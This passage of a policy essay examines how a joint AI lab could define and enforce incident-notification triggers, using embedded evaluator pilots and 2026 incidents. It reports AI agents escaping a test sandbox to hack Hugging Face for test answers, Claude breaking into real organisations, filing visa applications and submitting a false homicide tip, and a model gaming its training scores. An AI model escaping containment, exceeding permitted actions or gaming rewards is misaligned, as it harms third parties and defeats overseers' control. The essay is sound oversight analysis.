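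OpenAI's current pilot is an early test of resident observers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four participants: Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo's team of six would spend four months examining training, testing and internal use, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

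Critics soon said that the access was too narrow. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise.

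By early December, Apollo was complaining too. Its head of research said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

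The dispute is about a company that invited its assessors and could set their terms. A joint lab's council would be in a stronger position because it could use the founding agreement to give observers access to meetings, messages and logs. The council should also require management to tell every member government within a day of refusing an observer access. That rule would itself be a notification trigger, and a simple one to write, because a refusal is easy to recognize.

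Observers should also be free to contact member governments without the lab's approval. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time for the company to fix problems before publication. That delay makes sense when publishing a weakness would help attackers, but a confidential warning to member governments does not carry the same risk.

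Besides access, an observer needs enough expertise in frontier research to see that a result is odd, and the people who have it are the ones labs most want to hire. Observers also cannot watch everything. A person working 40 hours a week is present for less than a quarter of the hours in which models can run, and Chan and colleagues report that the Hugging Face incident involved about 1,200 agents. Observers would need automatic alerts, and somebody would have to decide which events trigger them.

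Resident observers would also depend on the staff they watched. Von Arx wants assessors to interview employees because employees can point out what the assessors have missed, but this gives staff influence over what observers notice. After a year of sharing an office, an observer may start to find the same risks normal as the staff do, or hope for a job at the lab. OpenAI's protocols provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A council could add fixed terms and pay observers itself, though frequent rotation would remove observers just as they learned how the lab worked.

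Even a skilled and independent observer can be ignored. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions.

### The four events without triggers

Suppose the invented lab had no triggers but sent its council a monthly report with every test score and the current plan, and gave two observers full access.

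The monthly report would show the new model's time horizon of 60 hours beside the forecast of 30, without anyone having to decide whether the gap was important. The delay would average 15 days, out of the 3.6 months by which the model was early. This would be acceptable unless the council voted on the next run before the report arrived, in which case an observer would have to tell the council about the gap.

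Observers would have the greatest advantage in the case of the unexplained safety result, which was difficult for all three kinds of trigger. A score within its normal range would attract no attention in a monthly table, but an observer who heard three researchers arguing about it could tell the governments that staff were puzzled, even if no definition covered the situation. The observer would need to be able to join the conversation or read the messages, and critics say OpenAI's assessors lack that access.

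Scheduled reports and resident observers work worst when a model reaches an outside computer system. The system's owner may need to know within hours, but the connection could happen at night, when no observer is at work. An automatic alert to governments would solve this problem, but it would itself be a fixed trigger.

An observer in the planning meeting would hear about a plan to move the six-week safety review to after the training run, perhaps before management had made a final decision. A monthly report might not arrive until the run had started. The observer would need to know what the council had approved and why the order mattered, so a specialist there only to study one part of one model would probably miss the significance of the change.

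### Whether a joint lab could do without triggers

None of the main proposals would rely on scheduled reports and observers alone. Charnock and colleagues keep a trigger for significant changes, and Chan and colleagues include incident reports among their indicators. Arnold and Llerena would allow longer deadlines for many events but still want a rapid response to the most severe. Chan and colleagues cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as one model for embedded supervision, and it requires the event notices described earlier as well as having resident inspectors at reactors.

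An observer also needs a rule about when to contact the governments. Even a rule as loose as "when you are worried" is a trigger, but the observer, who has less to lose from a report than the lab does, now decides whether it has been met. A continuous duty also requires judgement. US intelligence agencies, for example, must keep congressional committees "fully and currently informed", and somebody must still decide what the committees need to know.

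The evidence so far supports using scheduled reports and resident observers to shorten the list of triggers, while keeping triggers for events that cannot wait and for changes that management controls. A joint lab could study how short the list can be by running both systems for its first few years. Observers would record the events they considered important, and the council would compare that record with the notifications the triggers produced.

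Suppose that in one year the observers list 20 important events and the triggers produce reports on 15, with ten events appearing on both lists. The observers found ten of the 15 events that the triggers caught, or two thirds. If they found the same share of all important events, there were about 30 in total. The two systems together found 25, so both missed about five. In this example the council could not safely drop either system, because five events appeared only in the trigger reports and ten only on the observers' list. If the triggers added nothing to the observers' list for several years, the council could start to remove them.

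Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, can estimate how many events both the observers and the lab's reports missed, but it assumes that each misses events independently of the other. Subtle events are probably hard for both to catch, so the estimate would tend to be too low. Observers would also have to write their list before seeing the lab's reports, or the two would agree more than they should.

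## Would existing legal definitions have caught the AI incidents of 2026?

The drafters of a joint lab's founding agreement would have to define reportable events before any had happened. Legislators in California and New York faced the same problem. They wrote their definitions before the public learned of any of the 2026 incidents, so we can use those incidents to test the definitions. Because the state laws apply to companies that report to a regulator, the test tells us more about wording than about what a council would do with a report.

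### What developers must report, and how soon

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, divide these incidents into four categories:

1. a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
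2. a catastrophic risk that becomes real
3. unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury
4. a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define the term identically, according to Arnold and Llerena.

In Europe, the AI Act sets the duties and a Code of Practice explains one way to comply with them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter. Companies that decline to sign, such as Meta, must show that they comply by other means. The table gives the deadlines that Kodama and Chen list for California, New York and the Code.

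| Rules | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours from discovery |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days |
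| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

New York gives developers a fifth as long as California does to report an incident, but both states define a reportable incident the same way. If an incident falls outside that definition, developers don't have to report it to either state.

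Under the state laws, a theft of model weights is reportable only if it leads to death or injury, which might take months or never happen. But signatories of the European code have to report it within five days, while there may still be time to limit the damage. They must also send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

A joint lab could fall outside some of these rules even without immunity from national law. California requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to send quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A lab funded by government contributions may have no revenue in that sense. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A joint lab that never sold its models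 could argue that this exception covered all of them.

### The Hugging Face break-in under the state definition

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the agents responsible were its own. They ran on its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more powerful one it had not released.

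OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and put the agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. The agents got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, nobody told them to do this.

Arnold and Llerena checked whether the state laws would have required reports of the 2026 incidents. The first three categories of reportable incident require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incidents caused no such harm, so only the deception category could apply, and it requires several elements to be present at once.

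| Element | Why it may have been present | Why it may not have been |
|---|---|---|
| The model used "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | The agents got past OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers | They may simply have used every available means, and public accounts do not show whether they hid anything |
| This happened outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior" | OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking on a set task, not to provoke an attack on a real company | It was still a test of hacking |
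| The incident showed "materially increased catastrophic risk" | The agents carried out a real attack on their own | Most improvements in ability raise risk in this sense, and the attack caused little financial loss and no injury |

Arnold and Llerena consider the last element the hardest to establish, and conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. Requiring several disputed facts together makes a report much less likely than requiring any one of them alone. Suppose a company's lawyer put the chances that a court would find the three elements present at 70%, 80% and 30%. If the findings were independent, the chance of all three would be about 17%, and the lawyer could honestly advise the company that it probably did not have to report.

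The definition also requires knowledge that only an investigation can provide. To decide whether the agents were deceptive, someone has to read the logs and work out what they were trying to hide, but Arnold and Llerena point out that a report is meant to start that work. A complicated definition takes longer to apply as well. Apollo Research compares this to a company responding to a cyberattack, where the attackers have longer to do harm while staff debate whether the event counts as an incident.

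The state definition is not much of a fixed trigger, because "deceptive" and "materially increased" are matters of judgement. A rule covering any connection from a test environment to an unapproved address, like the one suggested earlier for the invented lab, would have required a report as soon as the agents reached the internet, whether or not they meant to deceive anyone. Drafters could have written such a rule in 2025, since labs already used sandboxes to keep models off the internet. The legislators chose to define catastrophe rather than failures of containment like the one in July.

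### What Arnold and Llerena would report instead

Arnold and Llerena would base the duty on whether information is likely to change what governments or the public understand about the risks. They suggest three kinds of information:

- information that is unexpected
- signs of advanced ability in high-risk fields such as biology and hacking
- evidence that safety or security measures failed

Developers would have to report any incident involving deception or loss of control, but incidents involving neither could also qualify. They would report the theft of a model even if it harmed nobody, and the duty would extend to models they have not released. Arnold and Llerena accept that this would bring in many more events, so they would keep the basic report short and reserve today's narrow categories for more demanding disclosures. Existing state laws already require little more than a date and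 a brief summary, so a wide definition would add little work for developers. A regulator could also revise the criteria, because an event that is surprising in 2026 may be routine by 2028.

The Hugging Face break-in meets all three criteria. But the underlying test, whether information would change someone's understanding, is close to the materiality test in securities law, and a manager reluctant to report an incident could similarly argue that it doesn't meet the test. A joint lab adopting these criteria would do better to treat any one of them as sufficient and to measure surprise against its filed baseline.

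### How long Anthropic took to find its own incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how OpenAI's disclosure led the company to check its own records. Anthropic began on 23 July, two days after the disclosure, and examined 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations.

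In each case, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access and asked it to break into a fictional target. The internet connection was actually open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. In the worst case, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's real data. In another, it published harmful software that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. Two of the affected organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third on 30 July.

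The review missed a set of transcripts, the written records of what a model did in each run. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth break-in, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first stage picked out 9.2 million of these, about 2%, for Claude to review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

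Two stranger cases followed in October. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to file 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised.

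In the other case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out sample tasks on randomly chosen websites when it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It posed as a possible witness and submitted a made-up tip, which Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) dates to 18 July. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the police had the tip on record but the email notification went to a spam folder, and that Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on 28 September.

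| Incident | Happened | Anthropic found it | Anthropic made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth break-in | January | August | 9 September |
| First three break-ins | April at the earliest | 24 July | 30 July |
| Visa applications | May and August | By early October | October |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 9 October |

The police tip was 83 days old when Anthropic made it public, and Anthropic did not know about it for the first 72 of those days. California's 15-day limit, had it applied, would have set a deadline of 13 October, which Anthropic would have met. A limit of 72 hours from discovery would have set it at 1 October. Even a report sent within an hour of discovery would have reached the police 72 days late.

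The break-ins follow the same pattern. The earliest of the first three went unnoticed for at least 85 days. Three days after finding the incidents, Anthropic told the organisations it could reach. The January break-in went unnoticed for at least 182 days. In all these cases, more than four fifths of the time between the event and the public report passed before Anthropic knew there was anything to disclose. The reporting period under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K would start even later, once a company had decided that the incident was material.

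This is a serious problem for the rules drafted earlier for the invented lab, most of which start the notification period when a result appears or an employee raises a concern. Employees can't raise concerns about incidents recorded in logs that nobody has read. Anthropic had the records of every incident. It had monitored some of its riskiest tests as they ran, but *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the company generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts afterwards.

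A joint lab therefore needs a duty to look for incidents as well as a duty to report them. Its agreement could require automated checks on the records of every test within seven days. With that rule and a 72-hour reporting deadline, Anthropic would have found the July tip by 25 July, if the check had worked, and reported it by 28 July, ten days after the event instead of 83. Auditors could easily confirm whether the lab had run the checks.

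The checks would still miss some events, as Anthropic's first review did. Immediate alerts would help more where they are possible. Since the July incidents, Anthropic has built a monitor that acts when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A joint lab could count its reporting deadline from that alert.

The reporting period should start when an alert is raised, even if nobody has confirmed it. In a different part of its work, Anthropic found that staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms, which left the tasks in use for longer. If the reporting period had depended on confirmation, it would not have started for those warnings.

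Outsiders could not be relied on to detect the incidents. Hugging Face detected its own break-in, but two of Anthropic's victims and the Philadelphia police did not notice theirs. Anthropic started looking because a competitor had published a report, so a notice from one lab can help another find its own incidents sooner. A council that hears of an incident elsewhere could require its lab to search for similar events and report back by a fixed date, even if the lab finds nothing.

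### A definition based on control

On 16 October 2026, a week after the White House said that AI developers must disclose incidents immediately, three US agencies published the closest thing so far to an official definition of such incidents. The guidance, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lists ten voluntary practices, including one on notifying the government. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the federal government's most detailed advice on securing test environments.

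NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" by what an AI agent does. The definition has three parts:

1. One or more agents take significant actions.
2. Neither the operator nor an attacker directed those actions.
3. The actions compromise policies, controls or security measures, explicit or implicit, that the operator set up to limit the task or keep humans in charge.

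Under the agencies' definition, an event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the organisation. Nobody has to prove harm, deception or a greater risk of catastrophe, the points on which the state definition was weakest. The agencies also distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target, though one event can be both.

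The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents easily fits this definition. OpenAI had blocked the agents' access to the internet, but they got out anyway, and an attack on a real company is clearly significant.

It is harder to show that Anthropic's four break-ins would have been reportable. Anthropic had asked Claude to attack something and set no limits on where it could look. The prompt stated that there was no internet access but did not forbid Claude to use the internet. A company that wanted to avoid reporting could argue that Claude did what it was asked, using a connection that staff had left open by mistake. The guidance addresses this in a footnote, which lists "exploiting a weakness or misconfiguration introduced by human error" as an example of a possible control incident. Anthropic now advises its testing partners to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access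 the internet". This is good safety practice and would also make reportable events easier to recognise.

In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a trigger that covered only unapproved connections could have missed the incident. The control definition covers it because the model exceeded what it was allowed to do with that access.

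Hoefer also considers the visa applications a probable control incident, because the model was assigned a practice form but moved to a live government process. Rules about hacking fit the applications poorly, since the State Department's systems worked normally and accepted forms that anyone could submit.

The police tip is the most doubtful case. Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The task was to invent and perform sample tasks on websites, which could include filling in a form. The incident is reportable only because the definition includes the word "implicit", and only if we assume that any operator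 who had thought of it would have forbidden false evidence in a murder case. That assumption is reasonable, but a manager could disagree. Whether one unread tip was "significant" is also open to dispute, and the agencies have left scoring severity for future work.

The definition leaves out some events a council would want to hear about. If an outsider tricks a model with hidden instructions, or someone has secretly trained it to misbehave, the agencies count its actions as instructed, so the event is not a control incident. This distinction is useful for research into why models misbehave. In a joint lab, however, an attacker who gained control of a model could be working for a government, possibly a member, so the lab would need a separate trigger for such attacks.

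### When nothing went wrong

The agencies define a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. An open internet connection in a supposedly sealed test is a clear example, even if no model uses it.

In Anthropic's review, Claude could have reached the internet in 141,006 runs. Six of these ended in a break-in, and some of the six repeated the same incident. If each of the remaining runs counted as a near miss, a lab would have to file about 141,000 reports, many with the same cause. A joint lab should instead report a faulty connection once and state how many runs it affected.

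"Reasonably foreseeable" is harder to apply to problems in training. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a version of its Mythos Preview model was gaming the scoring of its training tasks. The company resumed training from a copy that was three days older. In April it stopped changing its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Anthropic now suspects that the flaws it failed to remove contributed to the break-ins.

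In February, few people would have called a model's habit of adding too many disclaimers a foreseeable step towards hacking a real company. The agencies' near-miss definition would probably not have covered it, and no state law would have. A council could still have learned of both episodes through other triggers. Going back three days may count as a plan change, and a month-long freeze almost certainly does if the council approved the training schedule. The model's behaviour would count as an unexpected result if the lab had filed a claim that its training tasks did not reward cheating. If the agreement has separate triggers for plan changes and unexpected results, its definition of an incident does not have to cover everything.

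### OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment

Developers have started to write their own definitions. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* reports that in early September 2026, after news reports of more misbehaving agents, OpenAI said it was "past time" to set standards for when and how to share such incidents, and that it was working with dozens of regulators around the world. On 16 September it published a voluntary framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment, meaning model behaviour that goes against the developers' intentions. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company was also introducing a process for staff to raise safety issues internally.

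OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports on "unexpected or concerning model behavior" from the previous six months. That category covers much more than the state laws do, since behaviour can be concerning without hurting anyone. But OpenAI published all six reports on one day, which is closer to scheduled reporting than to notification. Some of the events could have been almost six months old by then, and a government deciding whether to stop a training run would need to know sooner.

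Misalignment is also an awkward basis for a trigger because it refers to the cause of an event, and opinions about causes change. On 30 July, Anthropic described its break-ins as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. On 31 August, it attributed them to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model explained away signs that it was on the real internet, and the other was a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Under a rule that covered only misalignment, Anthropic could have decided in July that it had nothing to report and in August that it did, although the events were the same.

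This is a reason to define triggers by what a model did and which limits it crossed, rather than by why it did so.

### Which wording catches which case

The table compares five possible wordings. "Arguable" means that a careful lawyer could defend either answer.

| Case | State-law definition | EU Code of Practice | Connection to an unapproved address | Control incident | Arnold and Llerena's criteria |
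|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Arguable | Arguable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's four break-ins | Probably not | Arguable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mythos 5 in the UK institute's test | Probably not | Arguable | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Visa applications | No | Probably not | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| False police tip | No | Probably not | No | Arguable | Probably |

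Whether the European definitions would have caught the break-ins depends on whether each breach was "serious" and whether the Act covers a model still under test. The connection rule would have caught the visa applications only if the approved list named the practice site and nothing else. It could not have caught the police tip, because the task was to visit random websites.

A joint lab could cover both October cases by adding another fixed trigger that applies whenever a model sends a form or message to a real person or organisation during a test, unless the test plan names the recipient. Monitoring software can record such messages, and staff would not have to decide whether the model's action was significant. Together with the connection rule, this trigger would catch every Anthropic case in the table and the Hugging Face break-in. It would catch the UK institute's case only if the model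 sent something.

Those two rules look good partly because the events they cover have already happened. The agencies' definition also fits, but it has the same advantage. The agencies published it on 16 October, three months after the Hugging Face break-in and a week after Anthropic disclosed the false tip. Only the state definition and the European code were in place before the incidents became public. The state definition did badly, and the code would not clearly have required a report in any of the five cases. On this evidence, drafters can define an event clearly once they have seen one like it, but they have a poor record of anticipating new kinds.

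A fairer test would use incidents that nobody had in mind when writing the definitions. A council could settle its definitions now, collect the incidents that labs disclose in 2027, and count how many each definition would have caught. The council would have little need for a general clause if simple triggers based on connections and messages caught nine out of ten incidents, but the clause would be essential if they caught only half.

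The published cases also can't be used to estimate false alarms, since companies chose to disclose them because they seemed important. Arnold and Llerena's criteria catch every case in the table, but so would a rule to report everything. To measure false alarms, several lawyers and engineers could separately apply each wording to a random sample of transcripts flagged by a lab's monitors, most of which are presumably harmless. Haustein and colleagues did much the same with invented disease outbreaks. The results would show how many needless reports each wording produces and how often careful readers disagree.

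Anthropic's new monitor should shorten the time between an event and its discovery, and a comparison of that interval before and after July 2026 would show by how much. If it falls from months to hours, a notification deadline that runs from discovery will work well enough for a joint lab. Otherwise, governments will still learn of incidents long after they happen, even with a better definition.

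## How staff can define events away, and what stops them

Someone has to apply even a well-drafted definition, and that person may hope the event falls outside it. Suppose a week before a council vote, the lab's director says some test tasks probably leaked into the training data and inflated the new model's 60-hour score. The director orders a repeat of the test before reporting anything.

A director who blames a score on a leak may be acting in bad faith, believing the score but wanting to keep it from the council until after the vote. Another director may honestly suspect a leak out of optimism, and may be right. The council isn't told in either case, and outsiders can rarely tell which motive is at work. A penalty may deter the director acting in bad faith, but not the honest one, who sees nothing to report.

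Even honest doubts about high scores can prevent many reports. If a model's ability is exactly at the threshold, each test has about a 50% chance of exceeding it. If the lab reports only when the first result and two independent repeats all exceed the threshold, the chance of a report falls to about 12.5%. The lab's records may show the bias, for example if staff repeated 12 of the last 15 surprisingly high scores but only two of the last 15 surprisingly low ones. The director's motive is much harder to prove, so the best safeguards don't depend on it.

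### Disputing the measure: the EcoHealth grant

In 2014 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gave EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, a five-year grant to study bat coronaviruses. Its partner, the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, made hybrid viruses by attaching the spike protein of one coronavirus to the "backbone" of another. Later in 2014 the US government paused funding for research likely to make certain viruses more dangerous to mammals, and in 2016 NIH asked EcoHealth whether the pause covered its plans.

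EcoHealth argued that it did not, but proposed to stop the experiments and tell NIH if a hybrid grew more than ten times as much as the original virus ("one log" in scientific terms). It also mentioned better growth in human airway cells as a warning sign. NIH adopted the growth limit but left out the warning sign. In The Intercept's *NIH Officials Worked With EcoHealth Alliance to Evade Restrictions on Coronavirus Experiments* (2021), the molecular biologist Richard Ebright compares this to a teacher letting a student write and grade the homework.

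The condition then changed several times, according to the Department of Health and Human Services' *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025).

| Date of grant notice | Condition |
|---|---|
| November 2016 | If growth exceeds the parent strain's by more than one log, stop all experiments with the virus and send NIH the data |
| May 2017 | None, because NIH left it out by mistake |
| June 2018 | If growth exceeds that of "wild type strains" by more than one log, notify NIH immediately; further research may need review |
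| July 2019 | None, because NIH decided that its policy did not cover the new work |

Researchers in Wuhan used the hybrids to infect mice that carried a human receptor. The Intercept reported that one hybrid produced a viral load 10,000 times the parent's, when the limit was ten times. EcoHealth included these results in its fourth annual report, in April 2018. Its fifth report was due in September 2019 but did not reach NIH until August 2021. NIH concluded that an experiment described in that report had possibly exceeded the limit and that EcoHealth had not given the required notice. NIH also said that the viruses studied under the grant were too distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19 to have been its source.

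EcoHealth disputed almost all of this. Its main arguments, which the HHS Office of Inspector General printed in *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), were that:

- the figures were genome copies, which include dead and incomplete viruses, whereas virologists normally measure growth by the concentration of infectious virus
- the difference between the viruses had disappeared by the end of the experiment, which used few mice and which nobody had repeated
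- both annual reports described the same experiment, and NIH had raised no objection after receiving the first one and discussing the work by telephone
- NIH had never set a deadline for notification
- staff had prepared the fifth report by July 2019, but NIH's online system had locked them out

The argument about genome copies has some scientific basis, but the grant did not specify a method of measurement. In a staff report, House Oversight Democrats point out that EcoHealth itself had supplied the genome copy measure to NIH. They warn that if EcoHealth's argument succeeded, others could escape similar conditions by using unreliable methods. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson told The Intercept that EcoHealth was "hairsplitting", because viral growth always levels off eventually.

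NIH staff compared the two annual reports and judged that the reports more likely than not described different experiments. The staff twice asked for the original laboratory notebooks. EcoHealth did not have them and forwarded the requests to Wuhan, which never supplied the notebooks. EcoHealth blamed the breakdown in communication on political tension between the United States and China.

The HHS Office of Inspector General agreed with NIH that an annual report did not count as immediate notification, but found no evidence that NIH had clearly explained how or when to notify the agency. NIH also took almost two years to ask about the late report, when it should have asked within 30 days. The auditors did not judge the science. According to House Oversight Democrats, NIH staff understood "immediate" to mean one or two business days, a deadline that would have been easy to write into the grant.

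The health department suspended EcoHealth from federal funding in May 2024, and the group fought the decision, as Chemistry World reported. EcoHealth dismissed its president, Peter Daszak, in January 2025. Later that month, the department's *Notice of Debarment of EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2025) excluded the group for five years. The accompanying memorandum cites the missed notification, the late report and the inaccurate claims about the experiments and the lockout, and rejects EcoHealth's reforms as too late to be believable.

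A joint lab could avoid much of this dispute by specifying the measure in advance and requiring staff to report when in doubt. EcoHealth could have told NIH in early 2018 that genome copies had risen 10,000-fold and that it distrusted the figure. Instead, it raised that objection three years later to argue that no notice had been due.

An instruction to report in cases of doubt may achieve little by itself. NIH's infectious disease institute told its staff to "err on the side of inclusion" when deciding whether to refer risky virus research for further review, but it referred none of EcoHealth's three grants to the Department of Health and Human Services. For one of them, it gave auditors no documents showing that it had considered a referral. The decisions may have been correct, but without written reasons nobody can tell whether staff followed the instruction. A joint lab should therefore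 require written reasons whenever staff decide that a doubtful event is not reportable.

### Relabelling the event

Officials can also accept the facts but avoid a duty by giving the event a different name. The US War Powers Resolution of 1973 gives a president 60 days to get Congress to approve military "hostilities" or to end them. President Obama ordered air attacks on Libya on 19 March 2011 and did neither within that time, as the Daily Herald reported.

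The State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, defended the operation in *Libya and War Powers* (2011), his testimony to a Senate committee. According to Lawfare's summary, he argued that "hostilities" was an ambiguous term and that it did not cover the operation, given the combination of a limited mission, low risk to US forces, low risk of escalation and limited military means. Koh had some support in the law's history, because Congress had deliberately left the word undefined.

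Senator Richard Lugar disagreed, citing reported strikes by US warplanes, according to CBS News. Government Executive's *Senators, administration clash over Libya operations* (2011) reports that most senators on the committee also disputed Koh's analysis, and that Senator Bob Corker called it "cute".

The American Prospect reported that Obama accepted Koh's interpretation over those of the attorney general, the Pentagon's chief lawyer and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which presidents rarely overrule. The comparison with notification is loose, because Congress knew about the bombing and the dispute was over its right to approve it. But a lab director could similarly ask several advisers whether a model's escape was a "safety incident" and accept the advice of the one who called it a "test anomaly". This would delay the report, much as a company postpones its deadline for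 reporting a cyber incident by not yet calling it material.

A person or small team outside management should therefore decide whether an event meets a trigger. Management could argue its case but not overrule the decision. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a risk monitoring team separate from the people who manage the risks, and such a team could do this job if it answered to the council.

The classifier would also need direct access to raw results. NIH had the expertise to judge the virus experiments but could not settle the dispute without the notebooks. Direct access would only partly solve this problem, because staff would still choose which tests to run. A classifier with too little expertise might accept the explanations of the people it was checking.

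### Declaring that a threshold has been reached

OpenAI and Microsoft had a related problem in their earlier agreements, which limited Microsoft's rights to technology developed before AGI and left OpenAI's board to decide when AGI had been reached. In both cases an interested party makes the decision, though OpenAI could gain from an early declaration and a lab's management would usually gain from a late one.

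In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel had done so. In April 2026, the companies revised the agreement again so that these payments continue until 2030 regardless of technological progress, up to a total cap.

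The panel took the final decision away from OpenAI, and the later change made the decision less valuable. A joint lab could do both. If every report of a capability jump automatically stopped training, staff would have a strong reason to argue that no jump had occurred. They would have less to lose by sending a report that only required a meeting. Automatic stops could apply at a higher threshold, although staff would have the same reason to dispute results near that threshold.

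The OpenAI agreement is weak evidence that panels work, since OpenAI had not formally declared AGI before the revision. A panel would also be slow unless its members were already on call. For a report due within 72 hours, a joint lab would do better to have a standing classifier, use a panel only for appeals, and send the report while any appeal is pending.

### Splitting one event into several

US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so people who want to avoid a report may deposit $9,500 at a time, which lawyers call structuring. In the Supreme Court case *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a gambler brought $100,000 in cash to a casino to pay a debt. After learning about the reporting rule, he went from bank to bank in a car the casino provided, buying cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each.

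Federal law makes it a crime to break up transactions to avoid a report, even if the money is legal. The Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors also had to prove that a defendant knew this was illegal, but Congress removed that requirement the same year. Banks must also add together the cash transactions that they know one person has made in a day, and nobody has to prove why the person divided the money.

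A joint lab should have to count related events together when checking whether they reach a reporting threshold. Suppose it must report any training run above 10^26 operations. Three runs of 4 × 10^25, each continuing from the model the last one produced, would total 1.2 × 10^26 without any of them reaching the threshold. An anti-splitting clause could require the lab to add up all runs in the same line of models over 12 months. It could also require the lab to add up delays to one safety test or increases in one budget. Adding up budget increases would catch repeated small rises like those that once escaped the Nunn-McCurdy law.

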